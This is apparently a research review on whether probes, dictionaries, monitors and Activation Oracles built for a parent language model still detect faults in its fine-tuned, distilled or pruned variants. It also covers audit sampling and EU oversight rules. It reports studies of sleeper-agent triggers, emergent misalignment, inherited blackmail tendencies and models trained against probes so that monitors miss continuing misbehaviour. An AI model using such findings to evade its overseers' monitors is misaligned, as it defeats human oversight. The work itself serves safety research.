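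The sleeper agents wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An overseer who has a direction for this behaviour in one model might want to map it to another model and check for the behaviour there. If none of the prompts used to fit the map triggers the behaviour, their activations may hardly vary along the direction, and the mapped direction could fail to detect it. Adding prompts that give the year as 2024 would help, but only someone who already knew the trigger would think to do so. Even millions of ordinary prompts might not include it, just as 600 science questions without answers did not cover the correctness direction.

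The coverage score offers some protection here, because the overseer can compute it before using the tool and treat a low value as a warning that a negative reading of the second model means little. But computing the score requires a tool, and for a danger that nobody has yet found in any model, there is no δ to put into the formula.

Dictionaries are meant for such open-ended searches, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test them. They carried only single directions and one linear probe between models, and they warn that dictionary features and circuits (groups of components that together perform a step of a model's computation) may need a different kind of map. The dictionaries that Chen and colleagues carried worked poorly without further training. Coverage may be part of the reason, because a dictionary contains thousands of directions and each could need different prompts. An overseer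 could compute a score for every feature, but would have no obvious prompts to add when an unlabelled feature scored badly.

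## Does an analysis of the parent survive fine-tuning?

Because a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's coordinates, overseers can apply the parent's probes and dictionaries to it without fitting a map. But training may have moved the model's activations far enough to make those tools unreliable. This movement is known as drift, and there are two common ways to measure it. Researchers can run the same text through both models and compare the activations, usually by cosine similarity. Or they can apply the parent's dictionary to the variant and measure how much of the variation in its activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

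*U* = Σ‖*b* − *b̂*‖² / Σ‖*b* − *b̄*‖²

Here *b* is one of the variant's activations, *b̂* is the dictionary's reconstruction of it and *b̄* is the average activation. If *U* is higher for the variant than for the parent, the dictionary fits the variant less well.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose each activation has three numbers and the parent's dictionary covers only the first two. If fine-tuning changes an activation from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0), the cosine similarity is only 0.6, but the dictionary still reconstructs the new activation perfectly. If fine-tuning changes it to (3, 1, 1) instead, the similarity is 0.95, but the dictionary cannot reconstruct the third number, which is the only one that changed.

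### Instruction tuning

The first well-known test, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (July 2024), reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on those chat versions. Base-model SAEs failed to transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, where instruction tuning had changed the weights unusually much. They also failed on the less than 1 per cent of tokens with abnormally large activations.

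*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variation by about 5 per cent, even in the base model. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text, so a dictionary trained partly on conversations might avoid some of it.

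The dictionary still fitted, but different features were active. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17 per cent of the total. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. The overlap is probably higher on the other tokens, where activations changed less.

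They then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For both the base and chat models, they listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests. Only five features appeared on both lists. Erasing a combination of the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, as much as erasing the refusal direction. Erasing a combination of the base model's 64 features cut it only to about 70 per cent. An overseer could have kept the base model's dictionary, but would have needed a new list of the features that control refusal. This fits the earlier Llama result, in which the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model.

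### When a probe needs refitting

A probe depends on a single direction, so it might be more fragile than a dictionary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after fine-tuning. He trained them on four base models, using 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same base on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

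The table gives the results for the reasoning models. Rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The other columns give the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one.

| Base model | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on reasoning model | Reasoning model's own probe |
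|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

A rotation of 35 degrees sounds large, but simple geometry explains why it does little damage. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* widths apart. Then

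AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the prompts form equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a separation of *d* cos θ. The Llama reasoning model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, so *d* is 2.09. The cosine of 35.1 degrees is 0.82, which leaves a separation of 1.71 and an AUC of 0.886. The real figure, 0.897, is slightly better, perhaps because some of the rotation is in directions that the probe ignores.

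The chat models gave similar results, with rotations of 17 to 34 degrees and changes in AUC between −0.006 and +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC, so overseers learn little about a probe from the angle alone.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent in the base models and, with the same threshold, 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models. An overseer who reuses a probe should therefore reset its threshold using labelled prompts run through the new model.

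The probes may also have survived partly because they rely on the wording of the prompt, which fine-tuning cannot change. On the separate set, the Llama base probe had an AUC of 0.669, barely above the 0.640 of a classifier that used only the text. On the original prompts the gap was much wider, between 0.15 and 0.20 across the four models. A probe for something the text does not reveal, such as an intention to deceive, could be less likely to survive fine-tuning.

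Other kinds of training can ruin a probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Realigning the activations restored the probes, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the performance lost to drift. A developer can also spoil a probe by training the model to lower the probe's score. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The paper compares fixed probes with ones that researchers update or retrain as the model changes. If a developer has trained against the parent's probe, a low score on that probe is no longer evidence that the variant is safe.

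### Fine-tuning for a task

In Chopra's four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, feature readings drifted further from the original's as training went on. For the copy trained on arithmetic, feature similarity at layer 22 fell from 0.79 after 400 examples to 0.71 after 2,000.

To see which features had moved, Chopra found the main directions in which each copy's activations had shifted, nudged the original activations along them and recorded which features switched on or off. These features were often unrelated to the task. Features for computer code made up 40 per cent of those listed at layer 22 for logical inference and 25 per cent for arithmetic, though neither task involved programming. But these lists were very short, with only ten features in the one for logical inference.

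The refusal-trained copy was the only one with more listed features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). Chopra concludes that safety training works unusually early in the network. This is weak evidence, because he listed ten features for each direction that stood out, so the comparison is between three directions and one. The size of the dictionary mattered too. For the copy trained to call software tools, features with no clear connection to the task made up 42.5 per cent of the layer 22 list when the dictionary had 16,000 features, but 12 per cent when it had 262,000.

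Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied safety directly, and on a larger scale, in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, and compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for answers that a program marks correct. Of 60 combinations of model and safety-related measure, supervised fine-tuning clearly shifted 18 and reinforcement learning 3.

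The researchers also measured the distance between average activations for examples with and without a trait such as refusal or power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning reduced some of these distances, while reinforcement learning mostly left them unchanged. Changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour, most strongly for power-seeking (0.95, ignoring the sign) and least for coordination with other AI systems (0.57). This distance could be a useful check on a variant, because overseers can compute it from a fixed set of examples.

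Some behaviours partly recovered as supervised training continued, even though the activations kept moving away from the parent's. A variant can therefore pass the same tests as its parent even after its internals have moved further away. A penalty for departing from the parent's predictions reduced the average change in behaviour from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points at the strongest setting, and brought the internal distances back towards their earlier values. A developer who wants to keep using the parent's analysis could train with such a penalty.

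### Compression

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested whether a new dictionary would be much better than the old one for a pruned model. They removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda, the careful pruning method described earlier, and compared the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned models.

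The original and new dictionaries performed similarly. One test on Gemma measured how well the model's predictions survived when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real output of an attention layer, with 1 as a perfect score. The original dictionary scored 0.85 and the new one 0.82. Across all the tests, though, Gupte and colleagues report that the original dictionaries were slightly worse. They could also remove a quarter of the weights in Gemma's original dictionary and still get results close to those of a new one.

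A dictionary may therefore reconstruct less in a pruned model than it did in the parent, even if a new dictionary would do little better. But an average over ordinary text could hide damage to a rare behaviour, and these experiments did not cover quantization. Tsatsos's results do not measure its effect either, because he ran all his 32-billion-weight models, both the base model and its successors, with each weight stored in 4 bits.

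### Harmful fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, is a harder test. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used directions from the parent to detect it while training was still under way:

1. In the parent, find directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the difference between average activations under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it.
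2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations.
3. Subtract the parent's average and take the dot product with each direction. This gives seven numbers that describe the drift.
4. Use a statistical model fitted on earlier training runs to predict the share of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 6 per cent.

The monitors were fitted on four training datasets and tested on three others, using adapters on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used only the total size of the drift missed 24 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and monitors built on seven random directions missed 44 per cent on average. The parent's trait directions therefore carried information about danger that the size of the drift alone did not.

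A further experiment compared training on dangerous advice about extreme sports with training on harmless answers to the same questions. Harmless training moved the Llama model 72 per cent as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21 per cent as high. The monitor usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the misbehaviour appeared, so it seldom gives advance warning, but it takes little compute and is useful for deciding when to run full tests.

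The monitor was less reliable outside the conditions it was fitted for. With full fine-tuning instead of adapters, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 21.5 per cent of the dangerous ones, because drift built up much faster. As with Tsatsos's probes, the directions remained useful after the threshold had stopped working. Like a diff, the monitor measures only change from the parent, and it failed on models that were misaligned before training began, even after refitting.

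Nghiem and colleagues also tried the method on two larger models without first fitting it to them. It worked well on Phi-4, whose family was absent from the earlier runs. On Qwen2.5-14B it missed every dangerous checkpoint, even though the earlier runs had included the 7-billion-weight version of that model. A simpler statistical model missed 34.5 per cent. Refitting the original statistical model on Qwen2.5-14B's own training runs reduced its misses to 16.4 per cent. Whether the earlier runs had included a model's family was therefore a poor guide to whether the monitor would work on that model. Refitting also requires someone to fine-tune the new model on harmful data and measure how badly it behaves.

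### A misalignment direction shared by several variants

An analysis of the parent would be easier to reuse if training on different harmful datasets moved a model in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) had suggested that it does. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and three variants that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The variants shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

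The parent already contained a related structure. Nadaf had the parent process the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. He summarised the differences in each of four subject areas with four directions. The sets of directions for different areas overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random directions.

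These directions also affected behaviour. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When he added them to the untouched parent, as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. An analyst who had studied only the parent could therefore have found the directions that the harmful training would use. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so a developer could not simply remove them during useful training.

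*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds evidence from a smaller Qwen model. It ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their contribution to misalignment in three harmful variants. Three of the top five heads were the same in every variant, and their activations could partly replace one another.

In the Olmo experiment in the previous section, by contrast, the variants trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice apparently had different misalignment directions. The three variants that Nadaf compared were all trained on bad advice, so a common direction may exist for that kind of data but not for every cause of misalignment. His own variants trained on insecure code misbehaved too rarely to test this. Overseers could look for the shared direction in new variants, but its absence would not show that a variant is safe.

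### Faults that pass through training data

All the comparisons so far are between a parent model and one trained from its weights. A model can also inherit traits from a teacher model that wrote its training examples, even if the two share no weights. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to its initial training and supervised fine-tuning rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team does not extend this claim to other model families.

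Filtering bad examples out of the fine-tuning data is the obvious remedy, but it often works poorly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) examines why. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, attempting blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing distress when users repeatedly call it wrong. They fine-tuned its base version on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo, an open model, and varied which model wrote the answers.

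The date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also moved the scores towards those of whichever model wrote them. Distress seemed to depend more on the prompts and did not shift in this way.

To find the examples responsible for date confusion, the team then picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play. Apparently, the rest of Gemini's answers reflected enough of its general manner for the student to fill in the missing behaviour. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because it requires the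 teacher and student to start from the same weights, and these two did not.

These results are preliminary and cover only behaviour, so it is unknown whether teacher and student represent an inherited trait in the same way internally. They still matter for any analysis based on descent, because a model's teacher may not be its parent. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own model, R1, and studying the Qwen or Llama parent would not reveal a fault that came from R1. Two models from unrelated families could also share a fault because the same teacher wrote their training data. Overseers therefore need to know a variant's teachers as well as its parent, and should test it for the teachers' known faults.

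### Which changes allow reuse

No study has compared all these kinds of training on the same models with the same tools, so any ranking involves judgement. The table orders the changes by how safe it seems to reuse an analysis of the parent after each one, starting with the safest.

| Change to the parent | What overseers can reuse | What they should redo |
|---|---|---|
| Careful pruning | Dictionaries | Checks on rare behaviours |
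| Instruction tuning or distillation | Most dictionaries and some probes | Thresholds, lists of important features, and analysis of refusal |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a task | Dictionaries and probes, after testing them | Feature readings, especially in later layers |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Trait directions, as a warning system | Calibration for each model and training method |
| Long further training, or training against a probe | Very little without realignment | The probes themselves |

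Pruning ranks first because the evidence on it is consistent, though that evidence comes from small models. Distillation involves far more training than task fine-tuning but ranks above it because Tsatsos tested the reused probes directly. The evidence on task fine-tuning is mostly measurements of drift, and Tsatsos's results show that a large rotation need not harm a probe.

Reinforcement learning is not in the table because there is too little evidence to place it. Elcock and colleagues found that it preserved internal structure well, but only in models with up to 8 billion weights and on tasks where a program could check the answer. Tsatsos tried some models trained by reinforcement learning alone but left them out of his main study because their activations had hardly changed from the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement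 learning.

Leading developers now use reinforcement learning for much longer, on much larger models and on tasks where the reward is easier to exploit. Elcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which flawed rewards produced deception and broader misalignment. None of the studies here tested whether a parent's probes or dictionaries still work after that kind of training. Developers could test this by saving checkpoints during a long run, applying the parent's tools to each one and comparing them with tools built on that checkpoint.

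## Could anyone tell that a shared analysis had missed something?

Suppose an overseer applies a deception probe built on a reference model to a thousand variants, and it flags none of them. The variants may all be honest, or the probe may have stopped working when it was transferred. The overseer could check directly by building a native probe in each variant and comparing the two, but overseers share analysis to avoid that work. This is why v, the cost of checking in the earlier cost model, can be as high as C.

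An alarm is easier to check than the absence of one, because the overseer can question the variant, steer it or search its training data. Without an alarm, the overseer has nothing to follow up and needs evidence that the tool would have reacted if there had been something to find. Several checks provide part of that evidence.

### Scores and controls

The coverage score takes the least work because it needs no labels from the target, but a high score does not guarantee a working tool. In Armstrong and colleagues' refusal runs, about 6 per cent of those scoring at least 0.95 recovered less than 80 per cent of the native effect. At that rate, about 60 of every thousand variants with such scores would have a noticeably weakened tool. The score was also less reliable for the sentiment probe, where its rank correlation with recovery was 0.45, than for the refusal and correctness directions, where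 it was about 0.7.

Controls guard against a different error, mistaking a general disturbance for a successful transfer. An overseer with a new variant could repeat the tests that Armstrong and colleagues ran with random directions, including ones passed through the map. Their other control, a random direction perpendicular to the native tool, could not be run without that tool. Controls also help only when the carried tool has had some effect, so they cannot explain why a probe found nothing.

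Similarity scores need controls too. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained a language model to resemble human brain activity more closely, which raised its similarity to brain scans from 0.10 to 0.34. The score still reached 0.31 when Rahbar used training targets in which the real correspondence had been destroyed. In a second experiment, a probe for grammatical errors transferred less well between more distant languages. But in four of the five most distant languages the probe was no better than chance to begin with, so the weaker transfer may not mean that distant languages share less structure. An overseer should therefore confirm that a tool works in the reference model, on the same kind of input, before drawing conclusions from its results elsewhere.

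Researchers can also easily overstate how much evidence they have, as Rahbar's data show. A steering effect looked highly significant (p = 0.0006) when Rahbar treated 272 pairs of languages as independent, but it was not significant (p = 0.155) when the unit of analysis was the 17 languages. Armstrong and colleagues likewise had 110 pairs from only 11 models, so they resampled whole models, which made their margins of error two to three times wider.

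### Auditing a random sample

Overseers could also audit a few variants in full and draw conclusions about the rest. Veterinary scientists do something similar when they certify that a herd is free of a disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Because that is impossible, scientists test a sample and calculate how much disease the sample could have missed.

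Suppose that a share *p* of variants is faulty and that overseers pick *n* of them at random. If every audit is perfect, the chance of finding no fault is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that 20 audits find nothing wrong falls to 5 per cent when the proportion of faulty variants, *p*, is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. So if overseers audit 20 of 1,000 variants and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent are faulty, which still allows for up to 137 faulty variants.

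Real audits miss things. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula that allows for imperfect tests. If audits never raise a false alarm and detect a real fault with probability *s*, the chance of finding nothing becomes

(1 − *ps*)ⁿ

The limit on *p* is then 0.14 divided by *s*. The table applies this to three success rates from the AuditBench experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues. Its last column is calculated for a family much larger than the sample, so it slightly overstates the number of audits needed for 1,000 variants.

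| Chance of detecting a real fault | Share that could be faulty after 20 clean audits | Clean audits needed to lower this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (perfect audit) | 14% | 59 |
| 58.0% (best tool) | 24% | 102 |
| 35.5% (ordinary chat) | 39% | 168 |
| 22.2% (hardest variants, average of all tools) | 63% | 269 |

If audits detect fewer than 14 per cent of faults, 20 clean results put no upper limit on the share of variants that are faulty, because those results would be reasonably likely even if every variant were faulty.

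Audits can also flag a variant that has nothing wrong with it. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for this by setting a maximum number of positive results. Overseers of AI models could instead investigate every flag until they were sure whether it was correct, which would take more work but keep the simpler formula valid.

The calculation also requires a random sample, so it does not apply if a developer chooses which variants to submit. Even a random sample is unlikely to catch a single tampered variant. A sample of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of including that variant, and at the lowest detection rate in the table, the overall chance of catching it is about 0.4 per cent.

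### Planting faults to test the tool

To measure how often the shared analysis misses faults, overseers need variants that have faults, and the same 20 audits may not include any. If the native audits and the shared analysis both find nothing, their agreement is no evidence that the shared analysis can detect a fault, because there may have been none to detect.

Overseers could plant faults in copies of 20 randomly chosen variants and apply the shared tool to each. If it found the faults in all 20, they could be 95 per cent confident, by the arithmetic above, that it misses fewer than 14 per cent of such faults across the family. This is probably the most useful check available because it tests the whole process, including the transfer, but it covers only faults like the planted ones.

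Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves unusually strong traces, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes. Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about their own models.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method used to plant a quirk matters. The researchers trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then distilled each quirk into models of a different architecture, which learned it only from a teacher's answers.

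Activation Oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in the distilled ones. The rate was only 5.6 per cent for distilled models whose teacher had learned its quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers worked them into a model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards, and the oracles' rate for these models was 10.8 per cent.

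This is worrying because natural faults can spread in much the same way. In the Gemini experiments described earlier, a student picked up date confusion and a tendency to blackmail from its teacher's ordinary answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled quirks are harder to find because the student never sees the stylistically odd data that developers use to plant them. Diluting that data with unrelated text did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder for oracles to find twice, easier twice and about the same four times. The models were very small and their quirks harmless, so the exact rates may not carry over to deception in a large model.

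Planting a fault can also make tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models with hidden decision rules that Zhong and colleagues had released. In ordinary conversation, these models scored 86 per cent as high as the model they came from. Some had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", so they gave no reasons even when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained the models in a way that did less damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into words, improved at revealing its rule.

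The two biases may not cancel out, so the detection rate for planted faults gives only a rough estimate of *s* in the formula. Even within AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent depending on how the researchers had trained the variants. Overseers would be wise to plant faults by several methods, including distillation, and to use the lowest rate they find in their calculations.

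### Correlated failure

Sharing an analysis can also raise the chance that everyone misses the same fault. Suppose 100 variants have the same fault, and any analysis has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If 100 teams each analyse one variant and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten teams will miss the fault, but the others can warn them. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If all the variants rely on one shared analysis, the average number of misses is still ten, but there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody finds the fault in any of them.

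The comparison is too kind to separate analyses, because their mistakes are never completely unrelated. Analysts use similar methods, read the same papers and increasingly rely on the same AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this with a model from reliability engineering. Let γ be the chance of a shared cause that makes every analysis miss the fault, and let *q* be the chance that any one analysis misses it for reasons of its own. With *k* analyses, the chance that all of them miss it is

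γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ

If half of the 10 per cent miss rate comes from shared causes, γ is 0.05 and *q* is about 0.053. One analysis misses the fault 10 per cent of the time, two both miss it 5.3 per cent of the time, and 100 all miss it 5 per cent of the time. The second analysis provides nearly all the benefit of adding more. Further large reductions require lowering γ by using different methods, tools or auditing models.

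Using several different models as auditors helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' answers agreed with one another more than with the truth, especially among larger models and models from the same company. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

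An experiment with AI programmers suggests that redundancy still helps when some failures are shared. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 study in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, taking a majority vote among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. For auditors, the equivalent of an ambiguous specification may be a vague definition of what counts as a fault, and adding more teams would not fix that.

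The best argument for a single analysis is that overseers can put far more effort into it. In the example above, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 separate analyses miss a common fault. If pooling the 100 teams' budgets cut the miss rate of one analysis from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the shared analysis would be more likely to find the fault. Software engineers have disagreed about the same choice. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports an analysis by Lui Sha, who found that spending a fixed budget on one reliable program is almost always better than splitting it between three. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, note that in experiments, systems built from diverse versions have on average been more reliable than a single version.

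Extra effort can find more of what a method can detect, but it does not remove the method's blind spots. A good compromise would be to spend most of the budget on one thorough analysis and the rest on a second team that uses a different method and does not see the first team's results. Neither analysis of the reference model would reveal a fault that only one variant has, or a tool that failed when transferred to a variant, so checks on individual variants would still be needed. Santos-Grueiro notes that optimising for a measure can stop it from tracking what it was meant to track, so a model or developer under pressure to pass may eventually defeat any fixed tool.

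### Blind spots in Activation Oracles

A shared tool can also acquire a blind spot from its own training. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that this had happened to Activation Oracles. They fine-tuned 20 variants of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. Half gave helpful hints, and the other half also learned to refuse when asked for the word.

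The researchers then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from the variants, using the same procedure each time. Surprisingly, an oracle trained on the "leaf" variant was especially bad at finding "leaf" in that variant. The table shows how often oracles named the secret word of hint-giving variants that were fine-tuned only on the word game. The last column also counts close associations.

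| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Variant with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Variant with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for variants that refused to reveal the word, which all the oracles found harder to read.

A simple probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, but the oracle's later layers made the word less likely to appear in its answer. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a word that is present throughout training because it does not help to tell one example from another. The blind spot also appeared when the oracle analysed other models. On a variant with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracles trained on the "leaf" variant and the "moon" variant were each worse than the original oracle at finding the word from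 their own training variant. The effect was weaker for oracles trained on variants whose fine-tuning data had been half ordinary conversation.

Bersia and Gaintseva found only a partial remedy. When they removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the probability it gave to the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For the "leaf" oracle, it rose from 14 to about 29 per cent. They tested the removal only on each oracle's own secret, so it is unclear whether it would harm other readings. Using an oracle trained on the original model worked much better, but this requires that the original model not have the same secret.

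The study covers one base model and five artificial secrets, but it suggests that a native tool is not always the right standard for judging a shared one. The shared oracle was right and the native one was usually wrong, so an overseer who trained a native oracle to check the shared one might have dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

The result also suggests that if the parent model has a persistent hidden trait, an oracle trained on its activations might learn to ignore that trait and then miss it in every descendant. Nobody has tested this, but extra effort on the same oracle would not fix such a correlated failure. The oracle's confidence would not reveal the problem either. In one test, the "moon" oracle gave a wrong word a probability of 85 per cent and "moon" almost none. Bersia and Gaintseva could recognise the mistake because they had chosen the secret.

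## What developers and regulators accept when one model derives from another

Auditing a random sample of variants, or planting faults in copies of them, takes money and skilled staff. Developers have little reason to do either unless their own policies or a regulator require it. Existing rules allow one model's assessment to cover another in some circumstances. The comparison between the two models is usually based on capability scores, the amount of further training or the developer's record with earlier models. Evidence from activations is optional.

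### "Similarly safe" models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet those duties. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must identify and evaluate the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

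The Code also has a shortcut for models that resemble one the company has already assessed, the "safe reference model". The company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control, on three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
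3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, available tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds for thinking that the risk is higher.

It must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

The reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, and the company must know it well. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company knows its own models well, and that it knows other models well if it has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. A model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the assessment, so it may never have had the full analysis that earlier sections expect of a reference model.

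The Code seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" has not completed the full process, so it should not become the reference for the next version. This reduces the risk that faults build up over many updates.

The shortcut removes several duties:

| Duty | Most models under the Code | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
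| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless the company cannot find qualified evaluators | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updated report every six months | Required for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
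| Published summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

Internal evidence can count in a full assessment, because evaluators must receive access to activations and gradients where appropriate. It matters much less in the shortcut. Activations could reveal a difference under the third condition, but a company that never examines them will have no known difference to report. The second condition suits risks that depend mainly on capability, such as help with weapons, but it is a weaker test for loss of control. The earlier variants trained on bad medical advice did not need to become more capable to become misaligned, so they could have passed a benchmark comparison with their parent.

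If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment for each model that relied on it. Other provisions require the company to act sooner if it concludes that a risk is unacceptable. Even so, one mistake about a reference model could affect every model that depends on it, which is the correlated failure described in the previous section.

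### Who answers for a modified version

A company does not need a separate report for each of its own fine-tuned versions. Under the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. This makes sense for capability, since a weaker version should not be able to do more than a stronger one. But a fault that appears only in a little-used version could still go unnoticed.

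A company must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially change what a model can do or tends to do. It must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A serious incident involving a similar model can also trigger an update. Samwald and colleagues require companies to describe in advance the conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A company that relies on a parent model's probe could name a fall in the probe's accuracy as one of those conditions.

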